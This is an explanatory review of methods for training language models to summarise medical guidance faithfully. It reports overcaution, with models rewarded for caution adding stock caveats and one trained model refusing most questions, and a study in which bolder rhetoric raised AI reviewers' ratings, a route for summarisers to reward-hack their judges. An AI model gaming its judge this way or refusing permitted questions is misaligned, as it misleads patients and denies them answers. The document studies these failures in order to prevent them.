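A model trained on a pair of summaries can learn any difference between them, including differences in length, tone or facts, so a pair that differs only in the word "not" leaves it little else to learn. This is because the DPO loss is unaffected by the words the two summaries share before their first difference. A summary's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the shared terms cancel out. For "we suggest not using" and "we suggest using", the loss depends only on what follows "we suggest".

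There is some evidence that training can make summaries more accurate. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained models to prefer the more accurate of two summaries of the same text. They paired a model's two most probable summaries, which usually differ by a few words, and kept a pair only if two automatic measures agreed on which was more accurate. BART, an older summariser, improved from 62 to 87 out of 100 on a separate measure of accuracy. Training on pairs of quite different summaries, labelled in the same way, raised its score only to 72.

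Each type of error in summaries of guidance needs its own training pairs and a counterpart, or the model may learn a habit instead of learning to read the source.

| Error | Preferred | Rejected | Counterpart the data also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | "suggests not using drug D routinely" | "suggests using drug D routinely" | Advice in favour, where adding "not" is the error |
| No recommendation | "makes no recommendation for or against" | "recommends against" | Genuine advice against, where "makes no recommendation" is the error |
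| Exception | Full summary | The same summary without the exception | A summary that invents an exception |
| Strength | "suggests" | "recommends" | Strong advice, where "suggests" is the error |
| Population | "adults over 65 without kidney disease" | "older adults" | A summary that narrows the population |

An entailment check cannot label the pairs on exceptions, because both summaries pass it. The label has to come from a list of what the source contains or from how the pair was made, for example by an editor deleting the exception from a correct summary. Liu and colleagues' rule that two summaries may differ by up to six claims would be far too loose, since the whole drug D summary has only six claims.

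Reversed versions are hard to make. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, first asked Llama 2 and GPT-4 to negate sentences, but the models kept changing other words to preserve the meaning. Rezaei and Blanco attribute this to training against false statements. They then wrote grammatical rules that add or remove "not", "n't" or "never", which correctly reversed 96 of 100 sampled sentences. Newer models may comply more often, but they may well resist a request to write dangerous medical advice. Rules would also be less reliable for "avoid" and "not routinely", so people should check every reversed recommendation.

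Errors introduced by editing may differ from the ones models make on their own. A sensible training set would include both, with the natural errors taken from several summaries that the model being trained has written of the same recommendation.

### When the source itself contains spin

None of these methods settles what a good summary of a bad source looks like. In the breast cancer abstract that Yun and colleagues used, the authors call treatment A "at least as effective" although the confidence interval allows for up to 14% faster progression. A developer has three choices for the preferred summary:

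- Repeat: "Treatment A was at least as effective as the other drug."
- Correct: "The trial did not show that treatment A was as effective as the other drug."
- Flag: "The authors conclude that treatment A was at least as effective. Their results are also compatible with it being somewhat worse."

Repeating a spun conclusion represents it faithfully but passes the spin on to the reader. Correcting it gives the reader better information but hides that the authors said something else, and with a guideline it would also attribute to the panel advice it didn't give. Reporting the conclusion and flagging the spin adds a sentence, but it is both faithful and informative, so it seems the best default, provided that the grounds for the flag are in the source. If they come from the model's training instead, the model may flag a recommendation as wrong when the panel has just overturned familiar advice.

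The same rule covers strong recommendations on weak evidence, where the rejected summary would be one that quietly softens the advice.

A model trained only on spun sources would learn to add doubts to everything, so each spun source needs to be paired with one without spin, for which the preferred summary has no flag. The 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from Boutron and colleagues' experiment have this form, but they are too few for training and would be more useful as a test. Zahraei and colleagues trained a model to prefer faithful reports of disputed claims and found that the choice of preferred answers matters.

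### Training models on negation

Researchers have long tried to train models directly to handle "not". In 2021 Hosseini and colleagues used "unlikelihood" training, which lowers the probability of an answer that a negation rules out. Rezaei and Blanco used Wikipedia text to train two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation and to tell the real next sentence from a reversed version. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" should be followed by "It didn't display any images" rather than "It displayed some images". This training improved results on a large test of questions about negated passages by 1.8 to 9.1%.

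Yoon and colleagues designed a method around the failure they had found, in which a model registers a "not" but repeats an answer it is confident in. They take the raw scores that a fixed copy of the model gives to each possible first token of the answer, with and without the "not", and exaggerate the difference:

target score = score without "not" + β × (score with "not" − score without "not")

They choose the smallest β of at least 1 for which some other token outscores the original answer by a set fraction of the original lead. Suppose the model scores "Madrid" 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, and 8 and 7 once "not" is added, so Madrid still scores higher. If the required margin is half of the original lead of 4, then β must be 2, which doubles both shifts and gives targets of 6 and 8. If Madrid had started at 14 and shifted by the same amount, the required margin would be 4 and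 β would have to be 4, so a more confident answer gets a stronger correction. They then train the model to match the targets on negated questions, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on ordinary ones.

The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B, trained on one collection of questions and tested on that collection and five others.

| Training | Changed its answer, same collection | Changed its answer, other collections | New answer of the right kind, other collections | Variety of answers, other collections |
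|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| Confidence-adaptive | 97% | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| DPO | 100% | 99% | 53% | 84% |
| Training on correct examples | 97% | 87% | 99% | 39% |

DPO trained the model to avoid the original answer so strongly that it often gave answers that were not cities. Training on correct examples made it overuse a few answers. The confidence-adaptive method avoided both problems and barely changed scores on general tests (78.0 before, 77.7 after).

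This is encouraging for questions such as "Which drugs should I not take?", where the model has to leave an answer out. Its value for summaries is less clear. To summarise "Do not offer drug E for mild asthma", a model has to keep both the "not" and the drug's name, which this training doesn't teach it to do. Given the damage from DPO, anyone who trains on pairs that differ only in direction should test whether the model still names the right drug and patients, as well as whether it gets the direction right.

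### Judges that respond to tone

Most of these methods rely on a language model's judgement, which may favour confident writing. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on 120 machine-learning papers. Two models rewrote each paper, strengthening or weakening one rhetorical feature at a time while keeping the methods and results the same. Five models, including one of the two rewriters, then reviewed every version.

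| Feature | Average change in rating, bolder version | Average change in rating, more modest version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Fancy language made almost no difference. The three features that mattered resemble selective reporting, raised certainty and overgeneralisation, so rewards based on ratings from reviewers like these would push a summariser towards the errors it is supposed to avoid. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently reduce the effect of rhetoric.

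The experiment probably overstates the danger for summaries. A reviewer has to judge merit, which legitimately depends partly on presentation, and has no source text for comparison. The rewriting models could also alter tables and the interpretation of results, so some rewrites may have changed the substance. Tone has much less room to influence a judge that only checks whether a summary includes the word "conditional", although Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that judges with checklists still overlook missing qualifiers.

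Before training, developers can test whether a summary's tone affects the judge's verdicts on accuracy. They can give the judge pairs of summaries with the same recommendation, one plain and one emphatic, and pairs in which the emphatic one has an error. If the verdicts follow the tone, the judge is not fit to supply a reward.

### Needless hedging

A model rewarded for caution may add caveats everywhere. Mahmoud and colleagues note that stock disclaimers can satisfy checklist items about safety, and in Pham and colleagues' experiment the copying penalty led the model to refuse most questions. A patient who reads "consult your doctor" under every recommendation learns to skip it, even where the guidance makes specialist review a condition.

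Training should reward agreement with the source's level of caution instead of caution itself. "Consider antibiotics" for sepsis should be penalised as much as "avoid drug D in all cases", and the table of pairs includes counterparts to teach this. The data is more expensive to collect because it must include enough strong recommendations as well as weak ones. Evaluators should also report overstatement and understatement separately, because a model that hedges half its summaries and exaggerates the rest could look well calibrated on average.

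### Whether the gains carry over

Gains from training on one kind of text often shrink on another. When Liu and colleagues tested their trained model on 1,000 patients from a newer database, GPT-4o flagged contradictions in 10.2% of claims, against 11.2% for the original model. The drop was one percentage point, compared with five on the first database, even though both databases come from the same hospital. By contrast, Pham and colleagues' method cut errors slightly more on new collections of questions (38%) than on familiar ones (32%). The confidence-adaptive training also kept most of its benefit on new questions.

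Newer models also have less to gain from this training. Training on Ye and colleagues' pairs added 25 points to BART's accuracy on news, but only 3 to Llama 3.2's and less than 1 to a small DeepSeek model's. All of these experiments on training for faithfulness used fairly small models, mostly with under 13 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 are more faithful to begin with, but they still drop conditions when they update guidelines.

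A developer could reduce the risk by training on guidelines from several specialties and testing on guidelines from others, issued by different bodies and using different grading systems. A model that has learned to interpret GRADE's "we suggest" may still misinterpret NICE's "offer".

### Prompts and verbatim quotation

Prompting takes almost no effort and sometimes works as well as training. In the test on bowel cancer guidelines, adding one sentence about strength and evidence corrected most of GPT-5.2's unsuitable wording. But results vary, and Peters and Chin-Yee's general request for accuracy backfired. A prompt also helps only when somebody thinks to write it. Most people who paste a guideline into a chatbot will just ask for a summary, and training changes the summary they get.

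Another option is to have a model without faithfulness training write several summaries and let a checker pick the best. With eight summaries to choose from, Liu and colleagues reduced contradictions from 11.6% to 8.3%, as counted by GPT-4o. That is a bit over half the gain from training, and the model has to write eight summaries for every one used.

The simplest alternative to summarising a recommendation is to quote it. In a collection of model answers that Pham and colleagues examined, human annotators had found 1.9% of copied sentences unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those the models wrote themselves. Quoting leaves words such as "suggest" unchanged, and ordinary software can check a quotation by searching for the exact words in the guideline.

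Pham and colleagues designed their method to discourage copying, but they acknowledge that the plain reward already produces verbatim quotation for applications that prefer it. The plain reward only partly suits guidance, because it also shrank answers to 14 words, and one accurately quoted sentence can mislead if an exclusion appears elsewhere in the document, as in WHO's guideline on sweeteners. Patients may also take "we suggest" for a firm instruction, because nobody has told them what the panel means by it.

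A good format would quote the recommendation with its strength and certainty, quote any exclusion or exception from elsewhere in the document, and then explain both in plain language. The model can still miss the right passages or contradict them in its explanation, so finding passages and explaining them accurately are the skills worth training. A reader who doubts the explanation can compare it with the panel's own words.
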